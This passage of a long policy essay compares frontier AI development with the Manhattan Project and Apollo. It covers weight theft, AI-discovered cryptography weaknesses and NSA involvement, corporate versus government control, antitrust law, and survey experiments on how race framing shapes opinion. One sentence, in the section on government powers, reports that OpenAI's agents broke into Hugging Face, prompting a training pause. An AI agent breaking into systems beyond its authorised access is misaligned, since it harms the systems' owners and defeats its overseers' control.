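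A rival that steals only a training method still has to find the computing power to use it, much as Kurchatov had to find uranium. The comparison with 1945 fails when a rival steals a model's weights, because it then has the finished model, while Fuchs could give Moscow only a description of a bomb. The rival can skip the training run, though it still needs some chips to run the model.

### How far behind are the open models?

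Anyone can get an open-weight model without stealing it, so the lag between closed and open models shows how long a capability stays out of general reach. AISI put that lag at four to seven months for hacking ability.

A delay this short gives Ord's argument some support, but comparing released models leaves out the ones that companies keep to themselves. Suppose an American company finishes a model in May, tests it for four months and releases it in September. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in November and releases it in December. The releases are three months apart, but the Chinese company reached that level six months after the American one.

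The measured gap can shrink while the real one grows. If the American company decides that its next model is too dangerous to release, its best public model stays where it is and the open models catch up, even if the company's private work has moved further ahead. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration has already rejected or pulled back several models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the real gap could also be smaller than it looks from America.

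The public gap is still the right measure for someone worried about criminals, who can use only what they can download, buy or steal. Unreleased models matter more for the balance between governments, but a single theft of weights could erase a lead in them.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In late 2026 AI companies faced a decision much like the one Szilard had pressed on his colleagues. Their models had begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transactions private. Anthropic published some of this work openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

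According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

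The New York Times described a similar request in early December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA reportedly wanted any further research limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The NSA disputed such reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

On December 2 the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained their part in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards.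 They were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but they announced no pause in research.

The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing research. Goldwasser supports giving defenders time to respond before anyone publishes a dangerous discovery. But she argues that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in continuing their research, but her argument doesn't depend on either interest.

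The strongest evidence against relying on secrecy is that two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, much as researchers at Columbia and in Paris both detected the neutrons from fission in early 1939. If a third company can do the same, silence from the first two will not offer protection for long. The lag between leading models and open-weight ones suggests that many more people could soon have models capable of trying, but the companies used unreleased models, so the wait may be longer than that lag.

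The closest parallel to the fission censorship is the companies' decision to withhold dangerous details voluntarily while telling their government. The 1940 committee did much the same, and it let research continue. The reported request for a pause went further, because it would have stopped the discoveries as well as their publication.

Defenders are in a much better position than in 1940, because a bank that learns its encryption is weak can replace it, while no city could protect itself from an atomic bomb by learning about fission. Secrecy therefore has to last only until enough organizations have upgraded. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, but some organizations could take years. New encryption also can't protect messages that spies have already copied.

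To get people to upgrade, the government and the companies had to reveal part of the secret. Saying that the newer standards were safe drew attention to the older methods those standards replace. A Chinese cryptographer in December 2026 could learn from a press release that there was something to find, whereas Georgy Flyorov had to infer this in 1942 from other physicists' silence.

Partial disclosure also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. One official reassured people that they didn't have to hoard food.

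Zaidi and Dafoe's concern about deliberation also applies to the government. VandeHei says the NSA examines unreleased models, and occasionally slows them, more than the public knew, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime." He considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. He may be right, but outsiders can't judge whether the agency stopped the right models for the right reasons. The NSA also breaks codes, so it has its own reasons to want some weaknesses kept secret.

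## What changes when private companies own the technology

American officials reportedly wanted AI companies to pause their cryptography research in late 2026, but they could only ask. General Groves could have ordered a pause in the Manhattan Project because the government owned its laboratories and plants and paid for all the work done there. Private companies did much of the work on the bomb, but on terms that no frontier AI company has accepted.

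DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's Hanford site for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any claim to the patents. Its executives remembered that the company had been called a war profiteer after the First World War. Apollo's contractors earned ordinary profits, but NASA still decided what they built. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, points out in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that in both programs the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work and seldom bought anything off the shelf.

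### Who sets the goal, pays, owns and decides

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | President and Army | President and Congress | Each company |
| Pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Investors, lenders and customers |
| Owns the product | Government | Government | The company that trained the model |
| Decides on its use | President | NASA | The company and its customers, or anyone if the weights are open |

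An AI company can move its chips from research to advertising whenever it expects to earn more that way. DuPont, which ran the Hanford plutonium plant for the Manhattan Project, couldn't have converted the plant to make a commercial product such as nylon.

Companies and the government have clashed most openly over who controls how the technology is used. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*, Anthropic accepted much of the request but kept two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The government blacklisted the company, and Anthropic sued.

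No contractor on the Manhattan Project could have set conditions on the use of its plutonium. But Anthropic's refusal covered only its own models, and it told the department it would help with an orderly move to another supplier. The military could therefore still get what it wanted from a company with fewer objections.

The government also has some informal power over what companies release. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which suggests that chief executives don't always make the final decision.

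### Corporate spending and the 0.4 percent benchmark

Five companies plan to invest up to $828 billion in buildings and equipment in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Amazon's share at $220 billion and Microsoft's at about $170 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, may spend up to $205 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, up to $88 billion.

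The Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) puts American GDP at an annual rate of $33.01 trillion, so the five companies' investment equals about 2.5 percent of GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 percent in their peak years, a share that would now be $132 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend more than that.

This comparison slightly overstates the companies' spending on AI. Their totals include Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, some of the money goes to other countries, and many of the new computers will serve existing customers rather than train better models. Nearly everything the Manhattan Project bought was for making bombs. But even if only a sixth of the $828 billion went to AI, that amount would still exceed the benchmark.

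Kuiken's program of $10 billion to $30 billion amounts to four to thirteen days of the five companies' combined spending.

In 1942 only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb. AI companies have plenty of customers and investors, but the computing capacity they want to buy is in short supply. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Google had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. If the government added $100 billion to this demand, it would at first mostly bid against Microsoft and Google for the same chips. Higher prices would eventually encourage suppliers to build more factories, but the companies' orders already give suppliers a strong reason to do that.

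Government money would matter much more if private money ran out. Over the year to September, the cash that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had left after their investments fell 70 percent, to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about this spending. If investors became unwilling to fund it and Washington still thought it was in a race, the government could pay for some of it.

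Public money also achieves more when it funds work that has no paying customer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. That sum is about one ten-thousandth of what the five companies are investing.

### What only a government can add

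A government can use a DX rating to put an order at the front of the queue, whereas a company can only offer more money. But a rating doesn't produce more transformers. If every AI company had one for every data center, they would be competing with one another again, while hospitals and factories waited longer. Priority ratings would speed up AI most if the government favored one company, which is a much larger intervention than the Commission's proposal implies.

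Governments are also better equipped than companies to catch spies. Laye says Silicon Valley has no background in the counterespionage that competition with China requires. A company can vet its own staff and secure its own computers, but it can't recruit informants inside a foreign intelligence service. IFP wants intelligence agencies to learn more about foreign AI development and to counter threats against American AI companies.

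The power that matters most to advocates of restraint is the authority to stop other people's work. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reports, but it could not pause Google's. Only the US government could make every American company stop at once, and only a government could negotiate the same limits with China.

None of these powers requires a budget like Apollo's. Advocates of speed and advocates of restraint could use the same priority ratings and counterintelligence, so they mostly disagree about what the government should do with its authority over the companies.

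### From contracts to nationalization

At present the companies build what they like and the government buys some of it. The government could instead sign a contract for a particular system, as the Air Force does when it orders a fighter jet, and add a priority rating so that the contractor got its chips first. It could also try to use the law behind those ratings to compel an unwilling company to accept a contract.

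Laye prefers a partnership modeled on Operation Warp Speed. The government would define the goal and the tests for whether it has been met, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups, coordinate computing power, and protect everyone involved from spies. Laye is certain that this would produce, within a year, an AI system that could speed up AI research tenfold, but gives little evidence for that date.

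By paying in advance, Warp Speed also overcame vaccine makers' reluctance to manufacture millions of doses that regulators might then reject. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine but did accept an order worth nearly $2 billion. AI companies don't have that problem and are already building data centers years ahead of demand. Only the shared tests and the security in Laye's plan would add something.

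A single project would go further and merge several companies' work under government direction, as Aschenbrenner expects. Nationalization, in which the government takes over a company, goes furthest. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, treats it as a drastic measure to keep available in case it becomes necessary.

A president probably couldn't seize AI companies without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A seizure would also secure less of an AI company than of a steel mill, because the researchers could resign.

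### The forecasting workshop

The best attempt to estimate how likely these arrangements are comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Some of the experts had worked at the Defense Department, the CIA or large AI companies.

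The participants assumed that by the end of 2035 somebody in the United States would build an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms go ten times faster. They estimated the chance that the first such system would come from a government-led project. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model.

Their average answer was 34 percent. The experts thought it more likely than the forecasters did, at 40 percent against 28. Participants also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the best possible estimate, and these ranges ran on average from 11 to 61 percent. The 34 percent breaks down as follows:

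| Form of government-led project | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One company working under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization of a company's project partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

Four participants favored the consortium because they thought the government wouldn't want to favor one company. One added that Congress might not have to pay for it, since the companies already had the money and needed only coordination. Four argued against any government project on the grounds that officials would rather support the private sector than replace it, and four on the grounds that the technology might arrive before the government had organized itself.

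Participants also saw how often the government had led the development of 35 earlier American technologies. It had led 78 percent of megaprojects, 63 percent of ambitious scientific technologies, 57 percent of dual-use technologies, 40 percent of general-purpose technologies and 23 percent of earlier advances in AI. Someone who thinks of AI as another Manhattan Project will therefore start from a rate of government leadership more than three times as high as someone who thinks of it as the next step in a mostly private industry.

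The figure for megaprojects now looks too high for AI. Anderson-Samways and Delaney counted projects that cost more than 0.1 percent of GDP and expected governments to lead them because governments have more money than any single private actor. That threshold is now about $33 billion a year, and Meta alone plans to spend four times as much. The other reasons for a government to step in, such as fear of China, have not weakened in the same way.

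The workshop's strict definition also excludes many projects with partial government control. A project would count as private if the White House could halt the company's training run but never took possession of the model. It would also count as private if the government acquired the model only after the company had finished training it, which three participants thought more likely than a government-led project. A low forecast for a new Manhattan Project is therefore compatible with deep government involvement in AI.

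### One project or several

A workshop of eleven people is too small to settle how likely a merger is, and this one didn't consider whether a merger would be wise. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the Oxford research group Forethought, addresses that second question. It tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, but says nobody should be very confident either way.

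Merging the companies would reduce the pressure to release models before competitors do. But some competition makes AI safer, because companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear responsible.

A merger could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Aschenbrenner hopes that pooling chips would lengthen it, leaving more time to be careful later. But China might respond by merging its own companies, and might do it faster. Forethought adds that if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, American leaders would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, however long their lead.

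The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would attract more determined attacks. If it grew large enough, it might also have more employees and buildings for spies to target than several smaller companies would.

Forethought's main objection to a single AI project is that it would hold too much power. Competing companies need revenue, so they sell the rest of the world access to their models. Each company's experts can also recognize wrongdoing elsewhere, such as an attempt to train a model to be secretly loyal to a small group. A single project could let outside firms sell its models and could submit to checks and balances, but its leaders would face no competitive pressure to keep those policies and could later abandon them.

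The comparison with the Manhattan Project obscures this drawback. A merger in AI would take away an existing market and independent experts. The Manhattan Project took away neither, because there were no competing bomb companies for Groves to close.

Forethought is less convincing about the alternative, in which several companies compete. It assumes that governments could fairly easily regulate the dangerous side of that competition. By September 2026 President Trump had rejected calls for such regulation, and the companies were still competing without it.

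### Sole authority and the least careful company

When private companies own the technology, a few chief executives decide whether to release a model. Gibbons compares this with an American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve a first nuclear strike. Most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear-armed countries already involve more than one person in the decision to launch.

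The comparison understates one part of the problem, because there is only one president but several AI companies. Suppose five companies each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

Requiring a second signature, as nuclear reformers want to do, could help a good deal. If it took two people at a company independently making the same mistake to cause a bad release, the chance of at least one bad release across all the companies would fall to about 5 percent. But two executives with the same information and financial stake are unlikely to judge independently, so the real improvement would be smaller.

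Competition also means that a company that slows down alone can fall behind, which is why the employees who signed the July 2026 statement wanted every company held to the same pace. But competitors can get into legal trouble for discussing a common pace.

### The antitrust suit of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development and improving safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favorably in public that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California.

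*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs consider the exchange an illegal agreement to keep AI progress slower than it would be under competition, and argue that this reduces the value of their subscriptions. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

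The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing privately to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, shares the fear behind the proposed slowdown and says AI could "kill us all" if self-serving private agreements govern its safety.

The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four executives publicly praising an idea is weak evidence of one. Amodei had written that the government should mediate such talks or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," which suggests he didn't think the companies were free to make a deal. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs, because he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

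Good intentions might not protect the companies if an agreement between them were proved. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

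Even a failed suit can discourage caution, because company lawyers may advise executives not to discuss safety with competitors at all. The plaintiffs would leave each company to slow down on its own, which the July signatories say competitive pressure prevents.

Antitrust law would not have been an obstacle to slowing the Manhattan Project, because the government owned the whole enterprise and did not need an agreement between competitors. In March 1942 Roosevelt had also approved a policy of postponing antitrust cases that would interfere with war production.

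Companies that want a similar antitrust exemption today have little political support. Huamani reports that Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy." Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.

Congress may not need to pass a new law, however. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, also lets the executive branch approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used this provision to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. The administration would first have to want an AI slowdown, and applying the provision to one would stretch the law, because Congress wrote it mainly to increase production.

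## Whether these comparisons change public opinion

People compare AI with the Manhattan Project or Apollo partly to win support for a policy. To find out whether the comparison helps, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts about AI, add the comparison for a randomly chosen group, and then ask everyone what the government should do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers must come from the comparison or from chance. An ordinary poll can't separate cause from effect. If people who think of AI as a race also want to spend more on it, the talk of a race may have persuaded them, or they may have already favored the spending.

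It is hard to vary the comparison while keeping the facts the same. A message that calls AI a new Manhattan Project usually also reports that a rival is catching up, and readers may be responding to that news rather than to the comparison.

### The 2018 arms race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an experiment that used the words "Manhattan Project" in a survey of 2,000 American adults. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

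All participants first read that leading analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars. The control group read nothing else. A second group also read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and work with American companies to stay ahead of China. This message quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official said that "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project" had put the country on a path to winning.

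The other two groups read that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't control, which could cause a catastrophic accident involving nuclear weapons. One group's warning ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The other's ended with Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world."

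All four groups then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Message | People | Agree: invest more | Disagree: invest more | Agree: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
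| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Danger, with Musk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Danger, with Hawking | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The message that mentioned the Manhattan Project had no detectable effect on either answer. Across the six comparisons with the control group, the only clear difference was that the Musk message reduced support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27 percent decrease, but the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

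The 27 percent is a decrease in an average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and the average was about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the Musk group. If they had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a decrease of less than 5 percent. The effect is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual standards of survey research.

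The result may also be partly luck. If each of six comparisons has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is about one in four. The Hawking message contained the same warning about accidents and had no such effect, so either the choice of quotation mattered a great deal or the result is fragile.

The experiment is also a weak test of the crash-program comparison. The memo described a Chinese Manhattan Project, whereas the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants an American one. The comparison appeared in the same message as a call for more spending, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The control group had also read about an arms race, and the statement about investment mentioned falling behind China, so every group saw AI described as a race. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment had only about a one-in-three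 chance of detecting a real five-point change in the share who agreed.

### Later experiments on how to describe AI

Researchers have shown that some messages about AI change what people want. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave some of their 2,142 American participants a text about how AI can save energy and others a text about how much energy it uses. A control group read neither.

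Most answers were on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29 points, and the positive text raised it by 21. Views on policy changed less. The negative text raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points, and the positive text lowered it by about 4, though that drop could be chance. The largest change in policy views was a 15-point rise in support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling among people who had read the positive text. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

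The two texts contained different facts, so the study partly tested the effect of information. The positive text and the subsidy were both about energy efficiency in buildings, which probably explains why the text worked so well. The more useful result for the Manhattan Project comparison is that the negative text changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. A speech about a new Manhattan Project might likewise convince people that AI is a race without making them want to pay for the project.

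Broader descriptions of AI can also affect public opinion. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a nationally representative survey experiment in which people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing movie robots made no difference by themselves. The experiment compared a hopeful description with a frightening one, and a historical comparison such as the Manhattan Project can be either.

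The most recent large set of tests covers messages about what AI is or how it can be biased, not comparisons to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, which ran between July 2022 and March 2023. In interviews, the researchers tried comparing AI to an amplifier, a credit score and a rigged game. In a pilot survey, people understood AI better after reading a one-sentence definition of it as a way of finding patterns in data. But everyone in the pilot read some version of the definition, so part of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

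*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, and messages about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. The study compared topics and measured willingness to act, not views on how fast AI should go. Still, this is the most discouraging result for advocates of restraint, because warning the public about AI by describing the atomic bomb relies on the theme of extinction.

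Being in a race can affect how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it built up a risk to the player that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that players took risks partly out of fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk. Because every pair was in a race, the experiment can't show how people respond when they only hear AI development described as one.

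### Beasts, viruses and small effects

Psychologists have studied metaphors for much longer than messages about AI. The best-known experiments are by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, who published the first set in 2011 as *Metaphors We Think With*. Participants read about rising crime in an imaginary city, Addison. Some read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus, but all read the same crime figures. In one version, 71 percent of the beast group proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54 percent of the virus group.

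Thibodeau and Boroditsky had first asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone wanted to catch the beast and kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading. Each metaphor therefore suggested a remedy that people agreed on.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the same effect when participants chose from a list of policies instead of thinking up their own solutions. Very few participants thought the metaphor had played an important part in their choice. If the same is true of AI, asking people whether comparisons to the Manhattan Project influenced them won't reveal much.

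Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, a 2014 follow-up by Gerard Steen and colleagues, added a group that read about crime without either metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they also asked for people's views beforehand. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, and the metaphor made no difference. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2015 reply, found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, and that the metaphors still had some influence after accounting for the shift.

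Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that a metaphor makes a message slightly more persuasive on average than literal wording does, but the effect varies widely between studies. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard's 2002 meta-analysis found an average correlation of about 0.07 between metaphor and persuasion. That is roughly equivalent to persuading 53.5 percent of people who read the metaphor and 46.5 percent of those who read the literal version. A seven-point difference could decide a close vote, but it is too small for most single experiments to detect reliably.

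Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project could shift average opinion less than a typical metaphor does, because people draw opposite lessons from the project. If the comparison made some readers want a similar program and just as many want a treaty, an experiment that reported only the average response could find no effect.

### What polls can add

Polls measure support for the idea of an AI race, but not what caused it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37 percent rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 10, and 72 percent rated it at least 6. Men, older people and people with more than a high school education gave higher ratings.

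People who said they knew more about AI also thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead in AI for the opportunities it offers, and that their worries about China leading come from their general views of China. This is plausible, but it rests on correlations. People who are enthusiastic about AI probably learn more about it and also want their country to be good at it, and in that case knowing more about AI didn't cause them to rate American leadership as more important.

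The public appears less committed in a poll that worded its answers differently. In June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent called it somewhat important and 22 percent said it mattered little or not at all. It was extremely or very important to 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, and to 56 percent of people 65 and older and 26 percent of those under 30. The two surveys used different scales, so they don't show that support has fallen since 2025.

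Many Americans already think their country is behind China in AI. In the Pew survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced and 12 percent said the United States was. The impression was already present in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked separate groups to rate each country's AI research. 53 percent rated China's above average or best in the world, and 46 percent said the same of America's. Advocates of racing therefore don't need to persuade much of the public that there is a gap, and neither did Kennedy in 1960.

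Most voters still put safety first when a pollster makes them choose. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Another poll, by America's New Majority Project, asked the same people twice how fast AI should develop. After they considered the prospect of China leading, the share who wanted policies for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits. This is the largest shift attributed to the idea of a race in any of these surveys. But the poll had no control group, and some people may have changed their answer because the second question made the pollster's aim obvious.

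Small changes in a poll question's wording can matter less than the alternative it offers. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. A question that compared the proposed review of AI models to the review of new drugs got 68 percent support, and one about a formal review that didn't mention drugs got 65 percent, a difference within the margin of error. By contrast, support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative was a data center with safety rules instead of one without. The institute favors such rules, but the result is believable because the two alternatives differ in substance.

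The strongest evidence on what people want from AI regulation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random, including whether they put innovation or safety first. Regulations that favored safety won about 56 percent of the time, and those that favored innovation about 44 percent. Whether the regulator was public or private, and national or international, mattered about a quarter as much.

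The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, but in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance. People in neither country preferred international regulation to national, which weakens the hope that voters will demand a new Baruch Plan. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety than everyone else, so policymakers may not share the public's priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the policies but not how they described AI, so their results don't show whether years of talk about a race would weaken the preference for safety.

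### One message or years of them

Nearly all these experiments measured opinions a few minutes after people read a single short text. Outside the experiments, the public hears about the AI race repeatedly. Transformer reports that the biggest technology companies constantly promote the idea of a race, including in newspaper advertisements and industry white papers.

Experiments in which people read a comparison only once could understate the effect of a campaign that repeats it. People tend to find a statement more believable after hearing it several times, and politicians may take up a phrase that keeps appearing in the news. The experiments may also have used mild material. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors examined in critical studies of political language are typically more negative and extreme than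 those used in experiments.

But an experiment with a single reading could also overstate the effect. An opinion that changes after one paragraph may change back within a week, and outside the laboratory people hear opposing arguments too. By 2026 the control group in any American experiment will also have heard about the AI race many times, so one more mention may have little effect even if the earlier ones had a large effect. Polls can't separate the effect of these comparisons from that of other events in the same years, including the release of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's success.

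### The experiment still to run

None of these studies varies only the comparison with the Manhattan Project or Apollo. A suitable experiment would give every participant the same description of a federal AI program, including its budget, goals and safety rules. One group would read only the description. Three other groups would also read a sentence comparing the program to the Manhattan Project, Apollo or the spread of electricity, with a different comparison for each group. Half of each of the four groups would also read that China was close behind, so researchers could separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of having a rival.

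Participants would then say how much they would spend, whether they would delay a model for safety tests, how much of the work they would keep secret and whether they would support a treaty with China. Beforehand, a separate sample would say what they think the Manhattan Project was and how it turned out, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 28 participants did for beasts and viruses. Some people may not know, and the comparison is unlikely to persuade them.

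The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of four groups, or roughly 6,300 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. That is about three times the size of Zhang and Dafoe's survey but less than half the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasted. To study repetition, researchers could send some participants a weekly news article containing the comparison for several months, and send the others the same articles without it.

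## Whether these comparisons change policy

A comparison can change policy by persuading officials, even if public opinion stays the same. Congress funded Apollo for more than a decade while polls found that most Americans doubted it was worth the cost. Officials also leave a record of laws, budgets and orders, so researchers can check what followed when one of them invoked the Manhattan Project.

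### Three tests

Three questions help to tell whether a comparison made a difference:

1. Did the government adopt the specific measures that the comparison implies? A new Manhattan Project would need at least a set goal, a budget to match and somebody in charge.
2. Did money or legal authority rise above its earlier trend?
3. Would the decision probably have come anyway?

Whether these comparisons change policy is the hardest question to answer, because nobody can see what would have happened without them. The best evidence is usually what policymakers were planning before anyone made the comparison.

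An older case, President Nixon's campaign against cancer, gives some idea of what success looks like. In January 1971 Nixon called for an effort like those that "split the atom and took man to the moon." Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget, nearly flat in the late 1960s, roughly tripled between 1971 and 1975. The comparison easily passes the first two tests, but the third is doubtful because Nixon had good reasons to act without it. The health campaigner Mary Lasker had lobbied for such a program for years, a Senate panel had recommended one in 1970, and Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible rival for the presidency, was already sponsoring a bill.

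### The Commission's recommendation in Congress

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. Axios reported that by February 2025, commissioners were showing their report to lawmakers and officials. Congress was mostly occupied with a large budget bill, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later.

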